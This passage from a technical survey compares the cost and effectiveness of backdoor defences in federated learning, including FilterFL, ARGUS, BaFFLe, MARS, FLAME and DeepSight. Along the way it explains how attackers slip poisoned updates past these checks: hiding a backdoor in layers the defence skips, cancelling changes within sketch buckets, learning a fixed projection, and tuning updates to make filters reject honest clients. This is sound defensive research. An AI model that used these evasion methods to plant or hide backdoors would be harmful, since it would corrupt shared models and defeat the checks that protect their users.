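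Most of this work doesn't depend on the number of clients. Training the generator requires many passes through the old and provisional models, but the server does it only once per round, and each client's model then processes just one image per class. The fixed computation is still large. In the master's thesis *Backdoor Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, Zaid (2026) identifies the two generative networks that FilterFL runs every round as the main obstacle to using it in long or large training runs. Running them only in scheduled rounds and keeping a record of each client's past behaviour cut the server's computation by about 80% and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 4%.

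The method assumes that the old model is clean. If a backdoor gets through undetected in one round, the old model in the next round already responds to the trigger, so the generator can't find a difference. Yang and colleagues report that the defence works even when 80% of clients are malicious. Zaid, however, found the original version weak when many clients were malicious or had very different data.

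*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) proposes generating inputs for which the clients' models make different predictions. The defense needs only these predictions, not the models' parameters. But the server can't trust clients to report their own predictions, since a malicious client could train a second, clean model and send that model's predictions instead.

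### Reconstructing a trigger from every model

FilterFL searches for a trigger once per round. Searching each submitted model separately, as ARGUS does, takes far more computation. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) present ARGUS in *Your Neighbors Know* as a defence for training without a server, in which each participant, or node, sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives.

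For each neighbour's model and each class, the node looks for a small patch that makes the model output that class whatever image the patch is on. It uses the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the output, to find the most influential region. It then improves the patch in R more gradient steps. If the best patch works on more than half of the node's validation images, the node flags the model.

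The node doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen, so it has to try all C of them. This takes about

neighbours × C × R

gradient steps, each over a validation set with at most one image per class. A gradient step takes a forward pass and a backward pass of roughly equal size for each image. Reconstruction therefore takes about 2CR times as much computation as running the same images through the model once. That factor is 100 for CIFAR-10, with ten classes and five steps, and 1,200 for TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and three steps. The validation set also grows with the number of classes, so the work per model grows with C². It is equivalent to about 1,000 forward passes for CIFAR-10, no more than Zhang, Xue and colleagues need, but up to 240,000 for TinyImageNet.

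In experiments where each node had three neighbours, a round on TinyImageNet took 292 seconds with ARGUS and 32.5 seconds without it, nine times as long. Reconstructing triggers made up more than 90% of the overhead. The relative slowdown was larger because the nodes did little training per round. But a server using the same search would have to examine all n clients' models, not three. Biswas and colleagues suggest focusing the search on classes that already look suspicious, which they estimate could reduce the main computation by up to a factor of 100 on TinyImageNet. They leave testing this to future work.

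The search also produces many false alarms. An honest node with mostly cat pictures will push its model towards "cat", and a neighbour's search can flag this as a backdoor. With very uneven data on CIFAR-10, nodes that used only their own search rejected 82% of all updates. ARGUS therefore has each node collect the patches found by the sender's other neighbours, which resemble each other if the backdoor is real and look random if it isn't. This lowered the rejection rate to 14% and added almost no traffic, because a patch is tiny compared with a model.

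In the main tests, where two of the 16 nodes were malicious, the average attack success rate was 6.9% or lower, compared with 47% to almost 100% without a defence. But the search can find only small patches, so it would miss a backdoor like the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted, which is triggered by green cars rather than by a patch.

### Sending the models to the clients

Clients have plenty of real, labelled data, which the server lacks. Having clients run the tests also saves the server computation, but the server has to send them the models.

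*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients test only the combined model. In each round, the server sends the new model and about 20 earlier accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients, called validators. Each validator runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it records how many examples of that class each model gets wrong and how many other examples the model wrongly assigns to that class. It then measures how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is an outlier, the validator votes to reject the new model. The server returns to the previous model if at least q validators vote to reject the new one.

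BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because nobody inspects individual updates. The amount of testing doesn't depend on how many clients contributed to the model. The clients chosen to train in the next round can validate the model before they start, which avoids an extra exchange of messages.

Sending the history uses the most bandwidth. With models of about 10 megabytes, each validator downloads around 200 megabytes. Andreina and colleagues expect that compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes. A client that returns within 20 rounds needs only the models it has missed, but this would rarely help with Google's keyboard, because its phones took part so seldom. Shortening the history can make validators miss attacks. With 20 models and q = 5, they caught every poisoned model on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and wrongly rejected at most 2.9% of clean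 ones. With ten models, they missed every attack on FEMNIST.

A rejection also discards the honest clients' work, and the server doesn't learn who was responsible. If one phone in 1,000 were malicious, 99.8% of rounds with 6,500 phones would include at least one, so persistent attackers could stop training. When Zhang, Xue and colleagues tested BaFFLe with four malicious clients out of ten, the average attack success rate remained above 45%. They used artificial triggers, which barely affect a model's errors on normal data, whereas BaFFLe's error test was designed for backdoors that respond to natural features, such as a striped wall behind a car.

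*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise between testing one combined model and testing every client's model. The server shuffles 50 updates and averages them in groups of five to make ten sub-models. It sends each sub-model to three clients that did not contribute to it, and they report the classes on which it performs badly. One report halves the sub-model's weight in the final average, and two remove the sub-model from the average. For a 3.67-megabyte model, the testers download 110 megabytes in total, compared with 550 megabytes if they tested all 50 updates separately.

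Grouping also hinders an attacker who scales up its update. An update scaled to replace the average of 50 clients is ten times too large for a group of five. It ruins the sub-model's accuracy, and the testers notice. If the attacker scales for five instead, the sub-model can pass, but it counts for only a tenth of the final average, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack over several rounds.

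*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) has clients examine one another's models. Each validating client runs the models on its own data and inspects the hidden-layer outputs as well as the final predictions, so it can detect a backdoor even when the predictions look normal. If every client tests every other client's model, n clients run n(n−1) tests. This number grows quadratically, as it does in pairwise comparison, but each test takes much more work because it requires a download and many forward passes.

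For a round with 50 clients, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Who tests what | Models run | Models downloaded for testing | What testers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server tests every model | 50 | 0 | Nothing |
| BaFFLe, ten validators | About 210 | About 210 | Combined models, new and old |
| Sub-models, three testers each | 30 | 30 | Averages of five clients' updates |
| CrowdGuard, everyone tests everyone | 2,450 | 2,450 | Individual models |

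For a 44-megabyte ResNet-18, the downloads total about 9 gigabytes for BaFFLe, 1.3 for the sub-models and 108 for CrowdGuard. With 10,000 clients, BaFFLe's total would stay the same, while CrowdGuard's would grow 40,000-fold unless the server limited the number of validators.

The last column matters for the clients' privacy. BaFFLe exposes little new information, since every client receives the combined model anyway. An average of five updates reveals more about each contributor, so Zhao and colleagues add random noise to the sub-models to limit this. When clients hold different kinds of data, each client in their method also reports which classes it has enough examples of, so that the server can choose suitable testers. CrowdGuard exposes the most, so it runs the tests in trusted hardware, where the validators can't see them.

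### Validators who lie

A malicious validator can vote to approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one. BaFFLe rejects a model when at least q validators vote against it, so q has to be larger than the number of malicious validators, or they could block training by themselves. It also has to be no larger than the number of honest validators who notice an attack. When attackers tuned their updates to pass the test on their own data, they fooled up to five of the ten validators. Andreina and colleagues calculate that the system tolerates up to 3.33 malicious validators out of ten if half of the honest ones miss an attack. In practice, even three may be too many, because q would have to be at least four, and only three or four of the seven honest validators would notice the attack. Two is a safer limit, though it still assumes that honest validators rarely object to a clean model.

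Sub-models have fewer testers, so the result depends more on chance. Zhao and colleagues consider 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and put the probability that a poisoned sub-model goes to three malicious testers at 0.0003, which they call negligible. But that is the probability for one sub-model in one round. With ten per round, it would happen about nine times over a training run as long as that of Google's Japanese keyboard model. Groups with two malicious testers out of three are far more common, and those two can remove an honest sub-model or let a poisoned one keep half its weight.

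CrowdGuard's server clusters the validators' reports to filter out dishonest ones, which works only if most validators are honest. ARGUS's protection depends on where the malicious nodes are in the network. In a ring of 16 nodes with two malicious nodes side by side, each malicious node had only one honest neighbour, so no other honest node could confirm that neighbour's accusations. The attack success rate was 48.5% on those two honest neighbours and averaged 5.7% on the others. When half of a fully connected network of eight nodes was malicious, Biswas and colleagues required three confirmations to protect honest nodes from false accusations. The honest nodes then rejected only 16.4% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate reached 26%.

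### Why no affordable test is complete

Hongyi Wang, Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Attack of the Tails* that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general. They considered a ReLU network, which is built from weighted sums and the function max(0, z), and a reference function that gives the correct output for every input. The task is to decide whether the two agree on every input whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. They showed that an algorithm that always did this quickly could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

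The theorem covers exact agreement on all inputs for the worst possible network. It therefore rules out a fast test that never fails, but not one that catches most of the backdoors attackers actually train. It also assumes that the defender has the correct answer for every input, which makes the task easier than in practice, where a server has at most a small set of clean examples.

The second result is closer to practice. If inputs are spread uniformly over the same range, an attacker can construct a network that differs from g only in a region whose share of all inputs shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates. For example, if a backdoor responds only when all 784 pixels of a digit image are in the brighter half of their range, a random image activates it with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴. Gradients don't help find the region either, because the network and g are identical everywhere outside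 it.

Real images are not uniformly distributed, and an attacker needs inputs that can occur in practice, but those inputs can be rare. In one attack, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues trained a model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. If one image in 100,000 activates a backdoor, 1,000 random test images will miss it 99% of the time. The server would have to test each client's model on about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one that activates the backdoor. For ResNet-18 and 100 clients, that is almost an hour of computation per round on the server above, which would still have to identify a single wrong answer as a sign of a backdoor.

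## How much time and energy checking takes in practice

Operation counts cover only the arithmetic. A server also has to load each model, move it between memory and processor, and run code that may be inefficient. Published timings mostly involve 10 to 30 clients, and with so few clients this extra work often takes far longer than the arithmetic.

### Nine methods on one processor

*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) timed nine methods on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics processor. The task in each case was to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients per round. The paper also tested the methods against 3DFed, an attack that adds noise to make malicious updates look different from each other, sends decoys, and adapts to whether the server accepted its earlier updates. Four of the 20 clients in each round were malicious.

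| Method | Seconds per round | Attack success rate (%) | Honest updates rejected (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.07 | 96.8 | 0 | 84.4 |
| FLAME | 3.87 | 97.5 | 55.6 | 83.1 |
| MARS | 6.57 | 9.9 | 0 | 85.1 |
| FoolsGold | 7.05 | 96.3 | 0.3 | 84.1 |
| FLDetector | 18.91 | 95.2 | 35.0 | 84.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 28.87 | 97.3 | 25.0 | 84.1 |
| FedCLP | 38.81 | 7.6 | – | 69.3 |
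| RFLBAT | 39.19 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 84.3 |
| DeepSight | 101.69 | 98.9 | 6.3 | 84.8 |

An attack success rate of about 10% means that the attack failed, because the test includes images that already belong to the attacker's target class, which is one of ten classes. Only MARS and FedCLP brought the rate that low, and FedCLP, which prunes neurons from every model, reduced accuracy by 15 points. DeepSight took 49 times as long as plain averaging and did not stop the attack at all.

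MARS is Wan and colleagues' own defence. It estimates how strongly each neuron could react to a trigger, which they call the neuron's "backdoor energy" (unrelated to electricity use). The server knows neither the trigger nor the clients' data, so it uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant instead, which it can compute from the parameters alone. This constant is the largest factor by which a change in the neuron's input can change its output. The server keeps the top 5% of these values in each layer and sorts the clients into two groups, putting clients with similar values together. It rejects the group with the higher values, unless the two groups are almost the same.

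MARS needs no test inputs and doesn't compare whole updates. To save more time, it skips the fully connected layers. MARS did not detect a backdoor planted only in those layers, but that backdoor didn't work even without a defence.

DeepSight takes about as long as its operation count predicts. Running 60,000 random inputs, the number used in the *Venomancer* tests, through each of 20 clients' models would take 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 132 seconds at 10¹³ operations per second. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *FedGrad* that running every client's model makes DeepSight hard to use in large systems.

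Operation counts do not predict how long the pairwise methods take at this size. Comparing every two of 20 updates takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations, which the same server could do in less than a thousandth of a second. Yet FLAME took 1.8 seconds longer than plain averaging, FoolsGold 5 seconds and Multi-Krum 27 seconds, although all three start with a similar table of distances or angles. Most of the difference probably comes from the code. For example, a Multi-Krum program may unnecessarily recompute the whole table after every selection.

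### Why the times cannot be ranked across studies

Multi-Krum took 28.87 seconds in Wan and colleagues' test but less than half a second in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Both tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, and the second used ResNet9 and an NVIDIA A800 processor. In the second test, Multi-Krum, the paper's own defence FedDAB and three other defences each took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The second test's smaller network and different hardware may explain part of the roughly sixtyfold gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

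Even the ranking of defences by speed changes between tests. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) timed eight aggregation rules on handwritten characters, with 30 clients per round and LeNet, a small image classifier. All took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds. RFA, which looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, took 0.39 seconds and Krum took 0.44. In the FedDAB tests, RFA was much slower than Multi-Krum. The method of Huang and colleagues, which reduces each update to three numbers before comparing clients, was also much slower than Multi-Krum. Simplifying the comparisons this way saves little time if computing the three numbers takes most of it.

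The timings also cover different things. Wan and colleagues timed everything from the check to the finished average. Obioma and colleagues reported only the time their defence, FeRA, adds, which is about 6.4 seconds per round for ResNet-18 and ten clients. They put this at 23% of the total round time. The rest of the round therefore took about 21 seconds, and the defence made each round about 30% longer.

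In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) trained a small neural network to detect attacks on computer networks, using ten clients and a defence called RepGuard. The server trains a reference model on its own clean data and favours clients whose models respond to that data in a similar way. Three versions of RepGuard took 7.7 to 9.8 seconds of server time per training run, on top of about 230 seconds of client training. Runs lasted three or five rounds, so the checks took roughly 1.5 to 3.3 seconds per round. Tusar and Sazid put the overhead below 4%, but it is 4.3% for the slowest version.

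In Tusar and Sazid's experiments, total running time varied enough to hide the time that checking added. Runs with plain averaging took 258 seconds on average, and runs with FLTrust took 233, even though FLTrust gives the server more work. They attribute the difference to variation in client training, so they timed the server's extra work separately.

RepGuard's extra seconds of checking gave little protection in the hardest test, where the trigger was a large amount added to several measurements of network traffic. The attack success rate was about 96% to 97% with RepGuard and 95% with plain averaging, although RepGuard did make the model better at its ordinary task. In a separate test with a trigger one tenth as large, RepGuard reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 10%.

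### Too few clients to show quadratic growth

These timings can't confirm that pairwise checking takes time proportional to n². Dao and colleagues varied the number of clients up to 100 per round, but timed whole simulated rounds, including training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested FedDAB's protection with up to 70 clients and its memory use with up to 100, but didn't vary the number of clients when they timed it. The largest round for which any of the five studies reports the server's time separately has 30 clients.

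Extrapolating from such small rounds gives a very wide range of estimates. FLAME's extra 1.8 seconds for 20 clients come to about 9.5 milliseconds for each of the 190 pairs. At that rate, 1,000 clients would take 79 minutes and 10,000 would take five and a half days, whereas the operation count gives two minutes for 10,000. The true figure depends on how much of the 1.8 seconds is fixed overhead, which timings at a single number of clients can't show. A useful experiment would time only the check, on one machine, with 20, 200 and 2,000 clients. Each tenfold increase in clients should eventually multiply the time by 100 if the check is quadratic, or by ten if it is linear.

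DeepSight's running time is easier to extrapolate because most of it goes into running the models one by one. At five seconds per model, a round with 6,500 clients would take nine hours on a single processor. The models don't depend on each other, so 36 processors could finish in 15 minutes.

Memory use clearly grows with the number of clients. FedDAB compares the signs of each client's parameter changes with the majority's, and its server stores each client's signs from three past rounds. This took 1.17 gigabytes for 20 clients and 5.9 gigabytes for 100, or about 59 megabytes per client. For the 8.5 million phones that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model, the same method would take 500 terabytes with a neural network of the same size. If the server stores each sign as a four-byte number, packing it into two bits would cut this to about 31 terabytes. But many of those phones took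 part too rarely to build up three rounds of history.

### When the check delays the round

In a synchronous round, no client can start on the next model until the server has finished the current one. The length of the round is therefore

time until the last accepted update arrives + checking still to do + averaging

Only the checking done after the last update arrives adds delay, because the server can do the rest while it waits for slow clients. It can run DeepSight's forward passes and compute MARS's neuron values as each model arrives, since both need only one client's model at a time. If updates arrive more than five seconds apart, a server using DeepSight only has to process the last model and run the final clustering after the last update arrives. If all updates arrive at once, all of the checking adds delay.

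Pairwise comparison can also start before all the updates have arrived. If 10,000 updates arrive in ten batches of 1,000, the server can compare the updates in each batch with one another and with all the earlier ones. When the last batch arrives, 81% of the pairs are already done. The rest take a little over 20 seconds, while comparing all the pairs at the end would take almost two minutes. However, the server has to read the earlier updates from storage again for every batch.

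Some steps can't start until the server has every client's update. FLAME needs all of them to compute the median length and cluster the clients. FilterFL needs the provisional average before it can start training its image generator, so almost all of its work delays the round.

How much a delay matters depends on how long the rest of the round takes. Simulated clients train on fast processors and send their updates almost instantly, so checking looks slow by comparison. FeRA's 6.4 seconds were 23% of a simulated round but would be 0.6% of the 18 minutes between rounds of Google's Japanese model. However, that model had 650 times as many clients per round, so checking would probably take longer. A delay of 100 seconds per round would have added three and a half days to the 38 days that its 3,000 rounds took.

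Time limits affect attackers too. Dao and colleagues point out that a server can refuse updates that arrive too late. In IBA, one of the strongest attacks they tested, each malicious client trains a trigger generator until it works well enough, which could make the client miss the deadline.

### From seconds to kilowatt-hours

A running time gives an estimate of energy once the power is known:

E = PUE × P × t + e × B

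P is the average power the server draws for checking, and t is how long the check takes. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and other overhead. B is the extra traffic the check causes, and e is the network's energy use per gigabyte. B is zero when the server checks updates that it has already received and can read.

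This estimate uses Wan and colleagues' times and assumed values for everything else. If the server draws 600 watts while checking (the 3090 Ti alone is rated at 450) and PUE is 1.2, the total is 720 watts. If each client is a phone that trains for three minutes at four watts, its training uses 720 joules, the same as one second of checking. The phone also downloads and uploads a 44-megabyte model, which takes about 3,200 joules of network energy at an assumed 0.01 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte.

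For one round with 20 phones, the estimate in kilojoules (3,600 of which make a kilowatt-hour) is:

| Defence | Checking | Training on phones | Network | Checking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 1.3 | 14 | 63 | 2% |
| MARS | 3.2 | 14 | 63 | 4% |
| DeepSight | 72 | 14 | 63 | 48% |

Over 3,000 rounds, checking would take about 1 kilowatt-hour with FLAME, 3 with MARS and 60 with DeepSight. The FLAME figure is probably too high, because a graphics processor that spends most of its time waiting for data draws less than its rated power. The network figure is the least certain. Network equipment uses much the same power whether or not it is busy, so an average per gigabyte overstates the energy one more transfer adds. Excluding network energy, checking's share of the energy would be 8% for FLAME, 18% for MARS and 83% for DeepSight.

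For a light check on 20 clients, the server uses little electricity compared with the phones. This would change with many more clients if the check is quadratic, because the phones' energy use grows only in proportion to the number of clients. It also changes when the server runs every model on many inputs.

Moving the checking to the clients can use more energy than it saves. In a round with 50 clients, testing every client's ResNet-18 on 1,000 images would take the server about 5.5 seconds and 4 kilojoules. BaFFLe's ten validators would instead download about 9 gigabytes of models, which would use about 330 kilojoules at the assumed rate of network energy use, or about 80 times as much.

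FedDAB also gives clients extra work. During training, each client compares how its current model, its previous model and the shared model represent every example. This is meant to make honest updates more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that it makes training slightly slower. If it added 10% to the training on 20 phones, the extra work would use about as much energy as FLAME's entire check.

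### What it costs to reject honest updates

When a filter rejects an honest update, it wastes the client's training and traffic. In Wan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME rejected all four malicious updates from a simple attack that scales up its updates, but it also rejected five of the 16 honest ones. Under the assumptions above, training and traffic for those five took 19 kilojoules, 15 times as much energy as the check itself.

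FLAME's minimum group size seems to determine how many updates it rejects. With 20 clients, the minimum is 11, and FLAME accepted 11 updates against the simple attack. Against 3DFed it again accepted 11 on average, but these included nearly all the malicious ones, so filtering raised the attackers' share of the updates from 20% to 35%. Multi-Krum also rejected a fixed number of updates, exactly four per round in both tests, and with 3DFed all four were honest.

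Filters reject honest updates even when nobody is attacking. Dao and colleagues measured this on handwritten characters, and also trained a model from scratch with each filter to see how accurate it became:

| Filter | Honest updates rejected (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 0 | 74.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 72.5 |
| FLDetector | 5 | 74.1 |
| RFLBAT | 7.7 | 70.7 |
| DeepSight | 25.6 | 73.7 |
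| FLAME | 39.3 | 72.6 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1 | 61.3 |

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates, so it rejected nothing. It should have matched plain averaging, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Differences of about two points may therefore be chance, and we can't conclude from this test that FLAME lost accuracy by discarding 39% of the honest updates. BackdoorIndicator clearly lost accuracy, because it rejected almost every client. It plants a harmless backdoor in the shared model and rejects clients whose updates preserve it.

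Rules that combine updates without rejecting whole clients can also waste the work of honest clients. In the same series of tests, the coordinate-wise median was the fastest rule at 0.33 seconds, but accuracy fell to 54.1%. FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy with no attackers present.

Final accuracy doesn't show how many extra rounds a defence needs. If progress were proportional to the number of honest updates accepted, rejecting 39.3% of them would require 65% more rounds. That would have extended the Japanese keyboard model's training from 38 to 63 days. The real increase should be smaller, because each additional client in a round usually contributes less than the one before. Rejecting that share at random would mainly make the average noisier, by about 28%. But filters tend to reject clients with unusual data, and if they reject the same clients every time, more rounds won't make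 up for the missing data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that FedDAB needs about as many rounds under attack as without one. That comparison uses FedDAB in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many rounds the defence itself adds. The number could be substantial, because the server accepts a client only if it lies within one standard deviation of the median on each of two scores. If honest scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of honest clients fail each test. If the two scores are also unrelated, 53% fail at least one.

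To avoid rejecting honest clients when there is no attack, MARS keeps both groups of clients if the distance between them is at most 0.03. Wan and colleagues found that this threshold rejected no honest updates in attack-free training, but a threshold of 0.02 rejected 8% of them and 0.01 rejected 43%. They describe MARS as insensitive to this setting because any value from 0.03 to 1 worked in their tests, but the default is the lowest value in that range.

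FeRA reduces the damage by giving suspicious updates a tenth of their normal weight instead of discarding them. It ranks clients against each other, so it can flag some even when all are honest. At the default thresholds, its main filter would flag about 10% of honest clients if its three measures were unrelated. Reducing the weights of flagged clients also makes the model's step smaller, because the formula doesn't scale up the other weights to compensate. If flagged clients held 40% of the total weight, the model would move only 64% as far.

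An attacker can also make the filter reject honest clients. Wan and colleagues had malicious clients train their models to have low "backdoor energy". With a strong enough penalty, their values fell below those of honest clients, and MARS rejected 97.5% of the honest updates while accepting every malicious one. The model's accuracy dropped to 10%, no better than guessing. Accepting the larger group instead of the one with lower values fixed this, but that method works only if most clients in the round are honest.

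## Reducing the work on a single server

A pairwise check takes about n² × d operations per training round. Special-purpose chips can do this work faster, and a server can reduce it by shortening the vectors it compares, examining only some layers, running the full check in only some rounds, or adding updates together in small groups and inspecting the sums. Each shortcut leaves something unexamined, and an attacker who knows what the server skips can try to hide a backdoor there.

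### Shorter vectors

A random projection replaces the d numbers in an update with k new ones, each a random weighted sum of all d coordinates. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, gives a value of k that is large enough to preserve the distances between n updates. In one standard form, if

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then some projection to k dimensions changes none of the squared distances by more than a share ε. The size of the model, d, does not appear in the formula.

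For n = 1,000 and a distortion of 10% (ε = 0.1), the numerator is 27.6 and the denominator is 0.00467, so k is about 6,000. At this size the lemma guarantees only that a suitable projection exists. For a 99% chance that a single random projection preserves every distance to within 10%, the same argument gives a k of about 7,900. Either way, the projected vectors of an 11-million-parameter model have less than a thousandth as many entries as the originals.

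But producing the short vectors can take more work than it saves. If every weight in the projection is non-zero, the server makes ndk multiplications, whereas comparing all pairs directly takes n(n−1)d/2. The projection therefore takes more work whenever k exceeds about n/2. With 1,000 clients and k = 6,000, it takes 12 times as much. Since k grows only with the logarithm of n, the projection starts to take less work than direct comparison at around 17,000 clients.

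A sparse sketch avoids this problem. The server assigns each coordinate at random to one of k buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds up each bucket. This takes one addition per coordinate, or nd in total. For 1,000 clients, sketching and then comparing takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations instead of 10¹³. For 10,000 clients, on a server that sustains 10¹³ operations per second, the arithmetic falls from almost two minutes to about a tenth of a second. The server still has to read all 440 gigabytes of updates once.

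The sparse sketch has a weaker guarantee because when two updates differ mainly in a few large coordinates, those differences can land in the same bucket and cancel out. Putting each coordinate into several buckets makes this less likely, but multiplies the number of additions by the number of buckets used per coordinate.

The server should draw the projection after the clients have committed to their updates, because the lemma applies only to vectors chosen without knowledge of the projection. An attacker who knows that two coordinates share a bucket and a sign can raise one and lower the other by the same amount, which changes the model but not the sketch. With 11 million coordinates in 6,000 buckets, each bucket holds about 1,800 coordinates, so the attacker can make these offsetting changes across almost the entire model. If the server keeps the random seed secret, it can draw the projection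 earlier and sketch each update on arrival. It should still use a new seed every round, because an attacker using a method such as 3DFed observes whether the server accepted earlier malicious updates and could gradually learn about a fixed projection.

New seeds are a problem for FoolsGold because it adds up each client's updates over many rounds, and the server can add sketches only if they come from the same projection. With a fixed projection, storing the histories of the 8.5 million phones that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model would take about 200 gigabytes at 6,000 numbers per phone, compared with 1.4 terabytes at 41,000.

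Comparing sketches of updates can't reveal more than comparing the full updates would. Wan and colleagues measured the angles between 20 updates, four of them produced by the 3DFed attack. The cosines between malicious and honest updates were around −0.08, while those between honest clients ranged from at least −0.54 to 0.77. The exact cosines therefore did not separate the attackers, so it makes no difference here that estimating them from sketches with 6,000 buckets would typically introduce an error of about 0.01.

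Principal component analysis (PCA) is a riskier way to shorten vectors. It keeps the directions in which the updates vary most but doesn't guarantee that the distance between any two updates is preserved. When Wan and colleagues used PCA to reduce the same 20 updates to two dimensions, the malicious ones were indistinguishable from the honest ones. PCA may also save little work, because when d is far larger than n, the usual exact method starts by computing the dot products between all pairs of updates, which is the work that shortening the vectors was meant to avoid.

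### Selected layers

MARS, a defence by Wan and colleagues, scores neurons only in convolutional layers and in batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the layer before them. Computing a score in a batch-normalisation layer takes a single division. MARS keeps only the highest scores in each layer, which also shortens the clustering that follows.

Discarding most of the scores also improves detection. MARS caught every malicious update from 3DFed when it used 10% or fewer of the scores, but only 77% when it used all of them. Most neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, so their scores add noise.

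Skipping layers is more dangerous because an attacker could use an unexamined layer to shut out honest clients, even if that layer cannot hold a working backdoor. In one test, a backdoor confined to the fully connected layer of ResNet-18, which MARS does not examine, did not work. Wan and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers produced almost the same features with and without the trigger, so the last layer had little to tell them apart by. But MARS accepted every malicious update and rejected every honest one, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 82.7%, compared with 85.3% for plain averaging.

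When the attackers also changed one or more blocks of convolutional layers, MARS detected every attacker. Under plain averaging, changing two blocks gave an attack success rate of 56.6%, and changing four gave 96.2%. In this network, then, a backdoor that works detectably changes the layers that MARS examines.

That finding may not carry over to other networks. Wan and colleagues describe fully connected layers as the slowest to examine, but when ResNet-18 sorts images into ten classes, its fully connected layer holds only about 5,000 of its 11 million parameters, so skipping it can save very little. In the vision transformer they also tested, linear layers hold 99% of the parameters, so skipping them would save almost all the work but leave almost nothing to check.

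Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, compare only the second-to-last layer. In one of their networks, this layer has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters, so each comparison takes about 1/150 of the work. They chose it because its weights have a larger norm than those of most other layers, which makes it a reasonable summary of the model. But an attacker can leave this layer unchanged and train the backdoor into the others, so against attackers who know the defence, Han and colleagues compare all the parameters.

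### Looking for signs of an attack first

Han and colleagues also try to avoid running their filter in rounds without an attack. In the first stage, the server computes the cosine between each client's model and the shared model from the previous round, and between each client's model and the one that client sent last time. If any cosine is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the server runs the filter as a second stage. It measures each model's distance from the previous shared model, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ.

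The average work per round is

first stage + (share of rounds that raise an alarm) × second stage

Skipping the second stage when the first detects no attack saves a lot only if the second stage takes much more work than the first. Here it takes about half as much, because it computes one distance per client (about 3d operations), while the first stage computes two cosines (about 6d). The main benefit is that the server doesn't discard honest updates in rounds where it detects no attack. Han and colleagues base the cut-off for removing clients on the "3σ rule", but in most experiments they set λ, the number of standard deviations, to 0.5. If honest distances follow a bell curve, a false alarm in a round without attackers would remove about 31% of the clients.

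The same two-stage arrangement could save far more computation with a slow filter such as DeepSight, provided that alarms are rare, which they may not be with many clients. If each honest client has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, a round with ten clients raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and a round with 6,500 phones 99.8% of the time. An attacker could also send one odd update per round to keep the full filter running.

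A well-disguised backdoor, however, may raise no alarm, because Han and colleagues compare whole models, and adding a short update to a long vector barely changes its direction. The cosine with the previous shared model can fall below 0.5 only if the update is at least 87% as long as that model. A crude attack that scales up its update may exceed this length, but an attacker who obeys a norm bound normally stays far below it.

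In tests with four malicious clients out of ten, the first stage was right in at least 93% of rounds about whether an attack was present. The attacks were random weights and model replacement, both of which change a model drastically. For backdoors, the paper reports the model's ordinary accuracy but not the attack success rate, so the results do not show whether the filter removed the backdoors.

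The published timings do not show how long the checks take either. They are for zero-knowledge proofs, with which the server convinces clients that it ran the defence correctly:

| Network | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 12 s | 21 s | 33 s |
| Text model | 34 s | 62 s | 96 s |
| ResNet-56 | 37 s | 63 s | 100 s |

A client can verify a proof in three milliseconds. If the server proved only the stages it ran, a round with no suspected attack would save nearly two thirds of the proving time, far more than the saving on the checks themselves. All these proofs cover a single layer. In an earlier version of the paper, Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) also ran the defence on 20 ordinary computers and laptops. Ten rounds of training a very simple digit classifier took 221 seconds in total, but they did not report the time for the checks separately.

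Even the first stage needs much more computation in the version designed for attackers who know the defence. The shared model is public, so an attacker can aim for a high cosine similarity with it. The server therefore builds a private reference in every round by running Multi-Krum on the full models, which requires comparing every pair of clients before it can decide whether closer inspection is necessary.

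### Inspecting rounds at random

A server can also choose rounds to inspect by chance, without waiting for signs of an attack. Suppose it inspects each round with probability p, and that an inspection detects a poisoned update with probability q. A poisoned round then escapes with probability 1 − pq. If the attacker poisons r rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − pq)^r

For a perfect check (q = 1), this gives:

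| Share of rounds inspected | 1 poisoned round | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
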